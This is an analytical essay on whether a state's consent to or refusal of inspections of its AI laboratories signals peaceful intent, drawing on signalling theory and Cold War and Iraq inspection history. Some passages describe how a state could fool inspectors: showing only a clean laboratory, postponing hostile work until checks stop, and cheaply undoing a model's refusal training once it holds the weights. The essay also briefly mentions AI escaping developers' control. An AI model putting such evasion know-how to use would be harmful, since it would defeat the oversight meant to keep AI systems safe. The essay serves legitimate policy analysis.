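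Yoder's main example is China. In the early 2000s it had shown no significant sign of wanting to overturn the existing order, but American observers knew that even a hostile China would have behaved well at that stage to protect its economic growth, so the United States hedged. China later moved from a policy of hiding its capabilities and biding its time to openly stressing its willingness to fight over Taiwan and the South China Sea. Observers still disagree about whether its goals changed. In a letter to the journal *International Security* that ChinaMed (2026) carried, a group of scholars argue that China has taken more risks as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals have stayed the same. If they are right, an observer in 2000 could have learned little from China's behaviour about how it would act now, even if its goals never changed.

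Rivals can believe a rising state's threats because a state that is willing to fight today will be more willing when it is stronger. For the same reason, its assurances become less reliable as it gains strength.

A follower that is catching up in AI closely fits Yoder's account of a rising state. The leader could try to hold it back, for instance by restricting its supply of advanced chips. A hostile follower would accept a lot of inspection to prevent that, and it probably has fewer technical secrets that the leader's inspectors would want. The leader should therefore treat the follower's consent as only weak evidence of peaceful intent.

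Yoder argues that other states worry less about the future intentions of a declining power, because it probably revealed what it wanted when it was strongest. The strongest state is usually the one in decline, but an AI leader might be the strongest and still be rising, since Patell and Guest note that a small initial lead in AI could compound into a much larger one. If so, the leader's past restraint is less reassuring than usual, because it has not yet faced its greatest temptation. The leader also has a different motive for accepting inspectors, because it has less reason than the follower to fear ordinary economic pressure and more reason to fear an attack before its lead has grown. Once its lead has grown, a hostile leader no longer benefits from having inspectors.

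However, Yoder notes that a state has a reason to reassure a rival only if the rival could otherwise protect itself in a way that hurts the first state. If B can do nothing to A, a hostile A may as well refuse the checks. *Supplementary Appendix for “Costly Concealment”* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) includes a case in which opposing A would hurt B more than the worst A could do to it. B then accommodates A whatever signal it sees, so a hostile A has no need to look peaceful. B should therefore give more weight to consent from a state that could have refused without suffering for it.

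Yoder reports that across models of reassurance, the greediest states consistently pursue their aims at once, even if this provokes opposition. A's consent to the checks is at least evidence that it isn't one of these states. But a patient hostile state is probably more dangerous to B, because it attacks only when it expects to win.

### Governments that change their minds

An honest signal can also go out of date. Theories of signalling usually treat a state's type as fixed, but elections and coups bring in new leaders, and leaders who stay in office change their aims. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift* problem and calculate in an appendix how much of it B can tolerate.

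Suppose A's signal has convinced B that A is restrained. There is a probability *p* that A becomes aggressive before it gains its advantage. B loses *V* if A then overwhelms it, and *c* if it starts a preventive war now. Holding back costs B *pV* on average, so B holds back only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*

If *c* is 10 and *V* is 100, B will accept a risk of up to 10% that A turns hostile. Suppose that each year there is a 3% chance that a hostile government replaces A's peaceful one and stays in power. If A will gain its advantage in three years, the total risk is about 9% and B holds back, but if it will take four years, the risk is over 11% and B attacks. B does so even though it correctly judged that the government that let the inspectors in was peaceful.

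If A's signal left B with some doubt, B can tolerate even less risk that A will change later. If B is only 95% sure that A is peaceful now, that risk can be no more than roughly 5%.

Patell and Guest present this calculation as a problem for tied hands, but it is a bigger problem for consent to inspections. Consent is evidence only about the people who gave it, while a penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive government should also restrain one that takes power later, unless the later government values conquest much more.

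B may also expect the change to be for the worse. Patell and Guest mention the adage that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and point out that no official has ever handled power on the scale of a decisive advantage. B therefore has no precedent to judge by, and may assume that officials who gain such power will want more. Patell and Guest suggest that continuous diplomacy would help by giving the rival fresh evidence of what the state wants. Repeated consent to inspections could do the same. But B would still be exposed if gaining the advantage changed A's intentions, because A would then no longer need to consider B's views.

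### Cooperation on a different issue

In the cases so far, a hostile A has had to pretend to be peaceful. Yoder describes a situation in which A might accept the checks sincerely, yet B would still learn nothing about the danger it cares about.

States can agree on some issues and clash on others, so an observer has to work out both what a rival wants on each issue and which issues it cares about most. Yoder compares this to an algebraic expression with more than one unknown, where the observer can't solve for one without knowing the other. Kydd has suggested that two states could begin with a trade treaty and, having reassured each other, go on to a security treaty. Yoder objects that a state may cooperate fully on trade but be hostile on security, in which case the trade treaty reveals little about whether it would cooperate on security.

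Checks on AI training and testing are in some ways like the trade treaty. A and B both lose if an AI system escapes its developers' control or helps a terrorist make a pathogen. Even a hostile A has reason to prevent this, so it may welcome inspectors who could spot a dangerous mistake in its laboratory. B can infer from A's consent that A takes accidents seriously, but B can't infer whether A would use AI against it.

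A hostile state has an incentive to encourage the confusion. Yoder notes that Nazi Germany in the 1930s presented its expansion as an attempt to reunite ethnic Germans, which suggested that its aims were limited. An AI power could likewise present its acceptance of safety checks as proof of peaceful aims in general. If inspectors found something awkward, it could blame a matter B cares less about, such as commercial secrecy.

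The same ambiguity can make a friendly state look hostile. In the late 19th century the United States quarrelled with Britain over several disputes in the Western Hemisphere, which mattered much more to Washington than to London. As the United States grew more powerful, those disputes ended in its favour, and the two countries mostly agreed on the issues that remained. A British observer who took the quarrels as a sign of general hostility would have been wrong.

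A weaker state may also leave B's most important interests alone because it is using its limited resources for other goals, and turn to them when it has more. Yoder thinks this is particularly likely for rising states. A follower in AI might accept strict limits on military uses while it has barely enough computing power for its civilian economy. It would give up little by accepting them at that stage, so B shouldn't assume that it will still accept them when it has computing power to spare.

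### The laboratory that visitors see

A can hide a hostile project that is already under way by choosing which site the visitors see, which team they interview and which model they test, and by doing the hostile work elsewhere. Soviet officials tried something similar when they showed Western visitors around biological laboratories in 1991.

The laboratory shown to inspectors may be genuine. Its staff may follow every agreed step and answer every question honestly, because nobody has told them about the other project. Inspectors who are good at spotting nervous or evasive people would have nothing to notice, and better tests of the declared model would not help either.

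Patell and Guest say that B would need to believe two claims to be fully confident that A's AI would never threaten its survival. The first is that the systems B knows about are unable or unwilling to help with an attack that would threaten its survival. The second is that there are no highly capable systems that B doesn't know about. A visit to a declared laboratory provides some evidence for the first claim and almost none for the second. To check the second, B might have to track large amounts of computing power across A's whole territory to rule out secret data centres.

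Even the first claim can become false after the inspectors leave. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo this training. B would therefore need to know that A had not altered the model since the test. A could also use an apparently harmless model for general scientific research and turn the results into a weapon, or use it to help build a successor without its restrictions. In each case, B may be in danger even if the inspectors described the model correctly.

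Selective display requires a second, hidden project, which needs chips, electricity and skilled people, and everyone who knows about it might talk. A state that can wait avoids these problems by not starting the project until the inspectors have stopped coming, so there is nothing for them to detect, however good they are. The risk of incidental detection therefore deters a hostile state that needs to work in secret now, but does much less to deter one that can postpone the work.

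### Can anyone know a great power's intentions?

Some scholars would consider all these difficulties predictable. John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, which a reviewer for the Independent Institute describes as the de facto handbook of offensive realism, starts from the assumption that states can never be certain what other states intend. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, defends this assumption by arguing that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to what it plans to do.

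Rosato summarised his reasons for policymakers in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). Only a few people know a state's plans for using force, and they have little reason to reveal them. Aggressors try to look peaceful so that their victims will relax, while peaceful states sometimes try to look dangerous to deter attack. Joining an international institution proves little if the institution can't punish a powerful member that breaks its rules. Past behaviour is a guide only if the state has the same leader, with the same goals, in the same circumstances at home and abroad. He includes new technology among the changes that can lead a state to revise its intentions, so his argument is especially relevant to AI.

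His 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, tests this view on cases where great powers supposedly did trust each other. Irfan (2023), in *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, lists them:

- Germany and Russia under Bismarck
- Britain and the United States around 1900
- France and Germany after the First World War
- Japan and the United States in the same period
- The Soviet Union and the United States at the end of the Cold War

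Rosato finds that in every case the two sides remained uncertain about each other. Irfan admires Rosato's book but questions the Soviet case, because the Soviet Union gave up the competition when it could no longer afford to compete, and so may not have been a great power by then. He also asks how the intentions of a few leaders become the intentions of a state.

These cases are well chosen, because trust should have been easiest to find there. But Irfan also notes that none of them led to direct conflict, so states can apparently remain suspicious of each other without going to war. Rosato has a good case that great powers cannot be *confident* about each other's intentions, but they may still learn enough to affect what they do.

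Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015), published in the same journal. Charles Glaser and Kydd are the best-known defenders of the idea that restraint can reveal a state's intentions. In Yoder's summary of their work, a state can show that its aims are limited by reducing its ability to attack. It can cut its forces, pass up easy chances to expand, sign arms control agreements, or buy defensive weapons even when offensive ones would be more efficient. A hostile state would lose more by doing these things, because it would want to use what it gave up. Rosato replies that great powers have rarely practised meaningful restraint, and that at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 they failed to agree on which weapons were defensive.

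Even if Glaser and Kydd are right about restraint in general, their argument gives limited support to procedural checks, because a state that lets foreigners watch its AI tests still has the AI. If it scrapped its bombers, it couldn't use them next year.

A stronger argument for inspections is Patell and Guest's point that an unsure rival may need only a little more confidence. Their discouraging results assume that everyone expects A to gain a decisive advantage. In reality, B may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that A is on track to get it, or that A would want to use it to destroy B. B may also expect any advantage to be temporary, in which case A's restraint has to last only until B catches up.

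Such doubts can determine whether A's consent prevents an attack. Suppose again that B will attack if it sees more than a 10% chance of being overwhelmed. If B is certain that A will gain a decisive advantage, it has to be at least 90% sure that A is peaceful, and A could do very little to make it that sure. Now suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 40% chance that A will get it first. The chance that A gains the advantage is then 24%. If B thinks A is as likely to be hostile as peaceful, it faces a 12% chance of being overwhelmed, so it attacks. If A's consent raises B's belief that A is peaceful from 50% to just 60%, the danger falls to 9.6% and B holds back. If B were certain of A's advantage, it would attack despite the same evidence. As AI improves and B's doubts about that advantage fade, A's consent may no longer be enough to prevent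 a war.

Yoder also rejects the sceptics' conclusion. He argues that reassurance is possible but harder than earlier models implied, partly because Kydd's model doesn't include a steady shift of power from one state to the other. In models that do, signals usually remain informative enough to avert a full preventive war between states with compatible aims, although damaging rivalry short of war often continues. As one remedy, he mentions that the declining state could maintain limited containment whatever the rising state does. A hostile rising state then gains less by pretending to be peaceful, because it will meet some opposition anyway. For B, this would mean continuing some of its own defences and AI work even after A lets the inspectors in.

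## Why might a cooperative state refuse?

A peaceful state usually has weak points that an enemy could exploit, and it can't open its laboratories to foreign inspectors without exposing some of them. If it turns the inspectors away, a rival may wrongly conclude that it is hiding a threat. Governments have misread refusals this way before, and in Iraq the mistake contributed to a war.

### Enough access to convince, too much to be safe

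Two rivals could agree to limit their arms, keep the same balance of power and save money, yet they rarely do. Each could open its territory until its rival was satisfied that it wasn't secretly cheating, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this much access may also help that rival win a war.

In their model, an agreement has to meet two requirements. The host, A, must be open enough that it would probably be caught if it cheated. It must also stay closed enough that the inspecting state, B, doesn't learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. Suppose we rate access from 0 to 10, and B needs at least 6 to be confident of catching A. If A keeps its military secrets far from the inspected sites, B might be tempted to attack only above 8, so the two can settle on 7. If the secrets are in the same buildings, B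 might be tempted from 4 upward, and then no level of access works, even though both governments would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

In the second case, the two sides fail to agree because B can't credibly promise not to use what it learns from inspections. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections had no effect on who would win a war, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because A would lose nothing by opening up completely.

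In the appendix to their paper, Coe and Vaynman find that without an agreement, the host stays closed even though everyone in the model already knows it is arming. Staying closed still protects its position if war comes. So a secretive state is not necessarily hiding what the inspectors want to find.

Britain between the world wars is the clearest case of a state refusing inspections without hostile intent. It opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would have shown how weak it was, so an observer who took its refusal as a sign of secret rearmament would have been wrong. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a dangerously low level, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Britain had also guaranteed France against a German attack, and inspectors would have shown the French how little Britain could do to honor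 that guarantee. France would not accept limits on land and air forces without inspections, so the powers agreed on no limits for them. They did limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could count without anyone's permission.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, but it had spent years obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived there. They also needed to question staff at the office that concealed the weapons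 programmes, but the same office ran his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites like these.

Senior American officials took Saddam's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman say no evidence supports the claim, made in many later accounts, that he was bluffing to deter Iran.

Iraq is an awkward example of a *cooperative* state refusing inspections, because Saddam planned to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. The Americans were roughly right about his intentions, although they were wrong about which weapons he had. His refusal was poor evidence about either, since he would have wanted to keep the CIA out of his palaces whatever he was planning.

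### Technologies in the dead zone

How much an inspection exposes depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two features. One is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors would see.

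| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart | Few obstacles to an agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Inspections would expose a lot, but states need few of them (warships) |
| Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart | States need close inspection, but it exposes little else (nuclear technology) | States need close inspection, and it exposes a lot (cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970) |

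Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

Efforts to ban anti-satellite weapons show that a state may refuse to prove a claim it believes is true because inspections would reveal too much. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks that began in 1978, the Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that they would not use the shuttle as a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. Inspections might have worked in principle, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information they disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks failed.

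Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. Military and civilian AI systems may differ only in their code, so inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings. Armies and companies will also both use AI for almost everything.

This is a strong argument against a treaty banning military AI, but it applies less to procedural checks. Inspectors who only have to confirm that A's laboratory ran the agreed tests don't need to decide whether the model is military. But they would still see a lot that A wants to protect. And if B hopes to learn about A's intentions, it wants inspectors to have enough access that they might notice a military project, which is the kind of access that a peaceful A with a legitimate military has most reason to refuse.

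### What inspectors could take home from an AI laboratory

In *Proving the Negative*, computer scientist and university AI officer Mark Daley (2026) considers a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor large training runs. He places the computing clusters used for training between missile silos and biotechnology in how easily they can be monitored. The clusters are large, use a lot of power and depend on scarce chips, so they are fairly easy to find. But one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, and an inspector can't easily look at one use without seeing the others.

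| What B's inspectors ask for | What they want to confirm | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs | A carried out the agreed steps | Training methods that B's laboratories could copy |
| Access to the model's weights | A tested the model it declared | The whole model, if they manage to copy the weights |
| Chip inventories and network traffic | A's use of computing power matches its declarations | A's bottlenecks, and how quickly it could mobilise computing power in a crisis |
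| Records of who used the cluster | No undeclared project ran there | Which facilities do military or intelligence work |

The damage depends on what B obtains. Stolen weights would give B the product of an expensive training run at once. Training methods would help B catch up, which would matter most if A is counting on its lead to keep it safe. Knowing A's bottlenecks and military users would help B decide what to sabotage or bomb.

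Collecting less information may not solve the problem, because B can combine what it collects with what it already knows. B might learn from a series of brief reports on chip use how often a laboratory runs experiments. Daley points out that B could match such reports with satellite images, power consumption, hiring and publications to work out when A's next model will be ready. Better AI makes such inferences easier. B can also store the data and analyse it later with better systems, so A has to consider what B might learn from it in five years.

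Better monitoring tools also make spying easier. Daley describes a loop in which state A fears what state B could infer, so A restricts access, which leaves B less sure that A is complying. Opponents of the agreement in B cite this uncertainty and demand more access, which makes A more afraid. If B's analytical tools improve, a peaceful A could therefore refuse a check it would have accepted a year earlier.

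### Honest states usually pay for reassurance

Leakage is one example of a wider problem. A state that makes a threat can often commit itself with a public promise, which does it no harm if the threat is sincere. Yoder finds few ways to signal peaceful intent that are as harmless to a sincere state. Cutting forces or passing up a chance to expand leaves even a peaceful state weaker. Arms control reassures a rival only if the treaty favours the rival, since a hostile state would gladly sign one that gave it an advantage.

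Public promises don't help much either, since experiments have found that breaking an assurance does a leader less political harm than abandoning a threat, or none at all.

Even if A is peaceful and trusts B completely, it may also refuse B's inspectors because of a third country, C. If C's spies can steal what the inspectors learn, then admitting them to reassure B makes A more vulnerable to C.

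According to Yoder, these drawbacks also help dishonest states, because they make peaceful states reluctant to offer more than small gestures, which a hostile state can copy with little sacrifice.

### Two Cold War refusals

President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, made at the Geneva summit in July 1955, called for the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, dismissed it as espionage.

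Inspections would have exposed much more new information about the Soviet Union than about the United States. Soviet analysts already learned a great deal about the United States from newspapers, public maps and congressional hearings, while American planners knew little about the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman find that Washington believed its openness put it at a disadvantage, and that this imbalance led it to favour inspections and Moscow to resist them.

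In the model of A and B, being believed is worth 10 to a cooperative state and 16 to a hostile one. Suppose that overflights would make a closed state lose 12 through leaked information. A cooperative state would refuse them because it would lose 2 overall. A hostile state would refuse if the flights had more than a 10% chance of exposing a hidden project, and exposure would make it lose another 40. In that case both types would refuse, so refusal wouldn't show which type a state is. Part of what the Soviet Union had to hide was weakness. American U-2 spy planes began flying over the country without permission in 1956, and their photographs soon suggested that it had far fewer long-range bombers than Washington had feared.

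Eisenhower's offer was weak evidence of American intentions for a similar reason. A hostile United States could also have made it, because it stood to learn a lot and had little to reveal.

An open society can be just as reluctant when the inspectors want to see something it keeps secret. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviets refused. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors could study stealth technology and industrial processes, and concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections. Leading AI laboratories are among the most secretive workplaces in open societies, so a democracy that runs one might have more to lose from inspections than its general openness suggests.

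The second refusal was over how many inspections to allow. By early 1963 both superpowers had accepted in principle that a complete ban on nuclear tests would need some inspections on their soil, because instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. As Daley recounts, Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a technical expert's judgment. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures. The treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

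The Soviet refusal of four more visits could be a sign that Moscow planned to cheat, but that depends on how much each visit would have exposed. Suppose each visit has an independent 10% chance of uncovering a hidden project, so three visits have a 27% chance and seven have a 52% chance. The other payoffs are as before.

| Leakage per visit | Cooperative state's net result, 3 visits / 7 visits | Hostile state's net result, 3 visits / 7 visits |
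|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 / 3 | 2 / −12 |
| 2 | 4 / −4 | −1 / −19 |

If each visit leaks 1, a cooperative state accepts an offer of either three or seven visits, while a hostile state accepts three but refuses seven. If each visit leaks 2, a cooperative state accepts three but refuses seven, while a hostile state refuses both. A state that accepts three visits and refuses seven could therefore be hostile or cooperative, depending on how much each visit leaks. American officials could have drawn a conclusion only if they had known how much Moscow feared spying, and they had no reliable way to find out.

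Washington's refusal to settle for three inspections is also hard to read as hostility. Daley, citing Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents of a test ban seized on the possibility that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but nobody was sure how practical it was. Opponents assumed it would be easy and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. A government facing such critics may reject an inspection scheme that its leaders would otherwise have accepted.

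### Checks that protect secrets

If cooperative states refuse because checks could leak their secrets, an obvious remedy is for B to check A's laboratory without learning anything else about it. Cryptographers have worked on this kind of problem for decades. In the simplest arrangement, both sides read and approve a computer program, A runs it on its private data, and B receives only the answer and assurance that A used the right program and data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such methods could let the United States and China verify an AI treaty without giving up their secrets.

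He cites a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They ran mutually inspected code on private data from more than one organisation without revealing each organisation's data to the others. B may need this protection too. If B's inspectors want to test whether a model can help make biological weapons, their questions may contain dangerous knowledge, and if A saw the questions in advance, it could train the model to pass.

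The demonstration relied on a family of techniques that includes confidential computing, in which hardware keeps a computation private. The newest AI chips support it, but its designers built it for commercial customers. Harack thinks it is good enough for ordinary commercial models but warns against assuming that it would withstand the United States or China. For state secrets, he proposes a data centre that both sides oversee and cryptographic records that would show whether A had supplied the true data from its earlier computations. He expects a robust system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Daley is less hopeful. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but that no one has shown this would work across a whole agreement against a determined state.

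Even if the technology works, it has a mixed effect on what B learns about A's intentions. In the basic model, leakage lowers each type's payoff by 6, and a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter the hostile state. If better methods reduce that loss to 2, the cooperative state's gain from accepting rises from 4 to 8. But the hostile state's gain before detection also rises, from 10 to 14, so deterring it takes a detection chance of 14/40, or 35%.

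Previously, only the cooperative state accepted an inspection with a 30% chance of detection. With leakage at 2, the hostile state has a net gain of 2 from accepting, so it accepts too. If B initially thought there was a 0.5 probability that A was cooperative, A's consent alone would previously have raised that probability to 1. Now consent leaves it at 0.5, and a clean inspection raises it only to about 0.59.

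The chance of detection would probably fall too. Harack counts it as an advantage that code, unlike a human inspector, can be designed to retain only what the job requires. Such a program would not detect an unexplained power cable, so a hostile A with a project elsewhere would have little to fear from it.

B might still want the new method. If the loss from leakage would otherwise be 12, the cooperative state refuses and B gets no inspection. If the method cuts the loss to 2, the state accepts, and B at least learns whether the laboratory follows its procedures. B should expect to learn more about the laboratory from the inspection, but less about the government's intentions from its consent.

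### False alarms

A peaceful A may also fear that the inspectors will misunderstand something innocent. Engineers lose logs, and a company may forget to declare a small cluster or may split a training run between two sites for ordinary commercial reasons.

Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model, but they note that a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain, because a state could keep its word and still be punished. If a false report lowers A's payoff by 40, as a true one does, and leakage lowers it by 6, a 10% false-alarm rate is enough to cancel the cooperative state's gain.

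A false alarm can also strike a hostile state whose real project the inspectors missed, so it becomes easier to deter:

| Leakage | False-alarm rate | Cooperative state's net result | Detection chance needed to deter the hostile state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 25% |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 35% |
| 6 | 10% | 0 | 17% |
| 2 | 10% | 4 | 28% |

Cutting leakage to 2 lets the cooperative state tolerate a false-alarm rate of up to 20%, so a peaceful A can accept inspectors who look hard and sometimes make mistakes. This is probably the best argument for protecting A's secrets even when B mainly cares about A's intentions.

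### How much a refusal should count

A state can't judge another's refusal without estimating how many peaceful states would have refused the same request. In a hypothetical group of 100 cooperative and 100 hostile states, 50 of the cooperative states and 70 of the hostile ones might refuse intrusive checks. If a safer method removed most of the risk to an honest host, only 5 cooperative states and 30 hostile ones might refuse, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of hostility.

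| Kind of check | B's belief that A is cooperative after a refusal | B's belief after acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive | 50/120, or 0.42 | 50/80, or 0.63 |
| Safer for the host | 5/35, or 0.14 | 95/165, or 0.58 |

Refusing the intrusive check barely lowers B's belief from its starting point of 0.5, but refusing the safer one lowers it a lot because A no longer has its best excuse. Accepting the safer check is slightly less informative than accepting the intrusive one.

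For now, most AI checks that would interest a rival government belong in the first row. The methods that would protect a great power's secrets don't exist yet, and a government is sensible to refuse to rely on commercial chips to guard military work. B should treat a flat refusal by such a government as at most slight evidence of hostility, and not as evidence of a particular hidden project.

If A says it refused to protect its model weights, B can learn more by proposing a check that doesn't require access to them. If A is peaceful and gave its real reason, it should be interested, or suggest a version it could accept. If A rejects one design after another, including those that meet its stated objections, B has more reason to be suspicious. Even then, A may be protecting a secret that it can't mention. Saddam Hussein, for example, could hardly have told inspectors that he was keeping them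 out of his palaces because they might help someone kill him there.

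## What did observers learn when rivals accepted inspection before?

Governments have let rivals inspect sensitive sites before, and in a few cases archives, defectors or an invading army later revealed what the host had been doing. These cases make it possible to check whether the rival reached the right conclusion, and whether it based that conclusion on the host's consent or on something else.

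The four cases below are well documented and had different outcomes. They can't show how often inspection succeeds, because historians mostly write about inspections that came before a peace, a scandal or a war, and few people keep records of visits that changed nothing.

| Host | What it opened | What opening cost it | What the checks could prove | What the rival concluded | What came out later |
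|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1986–88 | Land near a nuclear test site, army exercises, missile bases, a missile factory | Military secrecy, and the missiles it agreed to destroy | The size of explosions, troop movements, the number of declared missiles | Gradually, that Soviet aims had changed | Right about missiles and Europe, but a biological weapons programme continued |
| Argentina and Brazil, 1987–88 | Plants that could make reactor fuel or bomb material | Some industrial secrets, and arguments at home | Roughly what each plant was | The other side was not building a bomb, as most officials already thought | Right, though Brazil's air force had shown interest in a test |
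| Soviet Union and Russia, 1991–94 | Nominally civilian biological laboratories, but no military ones | Damage to its cover stories | The presence of equipment that was hard to explain innocently | There had been a weapons programme, and it might not be over | Right about the programme up to 1991; unsettled since |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Most of the sites inspectors asked for, often late | Risk to Saddam Hussein's personal security | That known weapons were gone, but not that none were hidden | In Washington, that Iraq was still hiding weapons | Wrong |

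### The Soviet Union, 1986–1988

The Soviet Union resisted foreign inspectors for three decades. It rejected the Open Skies proposal in 1955 and haggled over a handful of visits in 1963. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and began admitting inspectors in 1986.

In July 1986, American scientists with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private group, set up about a dozen seismic devices near the main Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1986). Thomas Cochran, a member of the group, hoped to show that such stations could monitor a ban on nuclear tests.

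This was a weak signal of intent, because a hostile Soviet Union would have had the same reasons to welcome the visitors as a peaceful one. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985, so the instruments had no Soviet explosions to record when they arrived. The site was not much of a secret either, as American spy planes, satellites and seismologists had watched it since 1949, according to *Historic Soviet nuclear test site offers insights for today's nuclear monitoring* (2008). Moscow also wanted a test ban, which the Reagan administration opposed, and the visitors were helping to make the case for one.

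The seismologists did help settle a technical dispute. Washington had charged that Moscow was probably breaking the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. The rock under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk carries shock waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada, so an analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet explosion would overestimate its size. Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Sovetsko-amerikansky proekt* ("The Soviet-American Project"), credit the scientists with showing both governments that monitoring worked and that the accusation was mistaken, and believe this restarted stalled talks.

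Governments took over in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet experts measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American experts measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. Each side could confirm how large the other's bomb was, but not why the other wanted such bombs. If the United States trusted the Soviet Union more afterwards, that was mainly because a measurement had cleared the Soviets of an old charge, and only slightly because they had agreed to be inspected.

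The Stockholm Document of September 1986 was more revealing. Thirty-five states, including both superpowers, agreed to accept up to three inspections of military activity on their territory each year, with no right of refusal. Inspectors could arrive within 36 hours of asking, and American officers used the right at a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. A state planning a surprise attack has to mass troops first, so it would have more to fear from such a visit than a state running an ordinary exercise. But a hostile state with no plans to attack soon could still accept inspections.

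The INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It was the first American treaty to allow American inspectors onto Soviet soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). Americans also kept a permanent watch at the gates of the factory in Votkinsk that had made the SS-20 missile. The factory had been closed to foreigners until then, according to the Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Because the factory still assembled a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, the Soviets were letting Americans watch the gates of a plant whose work was secret but legal.

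But the Soviet Union gave up much more than secrecy. It destroyed 1,846 missiles, while the United States destroyed 846.

Kydd uses Gorbachev's concessions to illustrate his model of reassurance. A Soviet Union that wanted to dominate Europe would have been less willing to scrap its SS-20 missiles than one that wanted to be left in peace, because it would have valued them more. On this reading, destroying the missiles was the signal, and the inspectors made it believable. The same reasoning applies to the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the December 1988 announcement that Soviet forces would shrink by 500,000 troops, and Gorbachev's 1989 decision not to rescue the communist governments of Eastern Europe.

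The order of events suggests that inspections alone did not convince Washington. American inspectors had been working in the Soviet Union for about six months when George Bush became president in January 1989. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said that month that the Cold War was not over, and suspected Gorbachev of trying to divide the Western alliance. These doubts faded later that year, as communist governments fell and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks.

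A rival account attributes the concessions to economic weakness. Soviet growth had slowed, the armed forces consumed a large share of national income, and the price of oil, a major export, collapsed in 1986. Irfan raised this objection to Rosato's Soviet case, and it also applies to Kydd's reading. Suppose that keeping the missiles was worth 5 to a cooperative Soviet Union and 20 to a hostile one, and that Western goodwill was worth 10 to either. Only the cooperative one would have scrapped them. If an economic crisis raised the value of Western goodwill to 25, both would have scrapped them, so the United States could not have learned from the scrapping which one it faced.

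The economic account explains the timing of the Soviet concessions better than their terms. A government that only wanted to save money could have stopped building missiles without destroying the ones it had or paying to host inspectors. Still, American officials could not know how a hostile Soviet Union with the same economic problems would have acted, so their caution in early 1989 was reasonable. Rosato reviews many of the same concessions in his chapter *The End of the Cold War* and thinks the two sides never really trusted each other's intentions.

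The concessions are also hard to separate from Gorbachev himself. Margaret Thatcher said in December 1984, before he had conceded anything, that she could do business with him. Trust may have come first on the Soviet side too, since Gorbachev probably needed some confidence in Reagan before he would let American officers into missile bases.

The Americans were right to believe the missiles were gone. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record of nuclear inspections and found no known major failure in the INF system. Baker also notes that the superpowers accepted inspections of these missiles before inspections of long-range ones, where more was at stake.

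### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s the military governments of Argentina and Brazil worked on nuclear technology that international inspectors could not see. Neither country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they thought unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. In November 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a plant in Patagonia that it had kept secret. Enrichment can produce fuel for reactors or, at higher levels, material for bombs.

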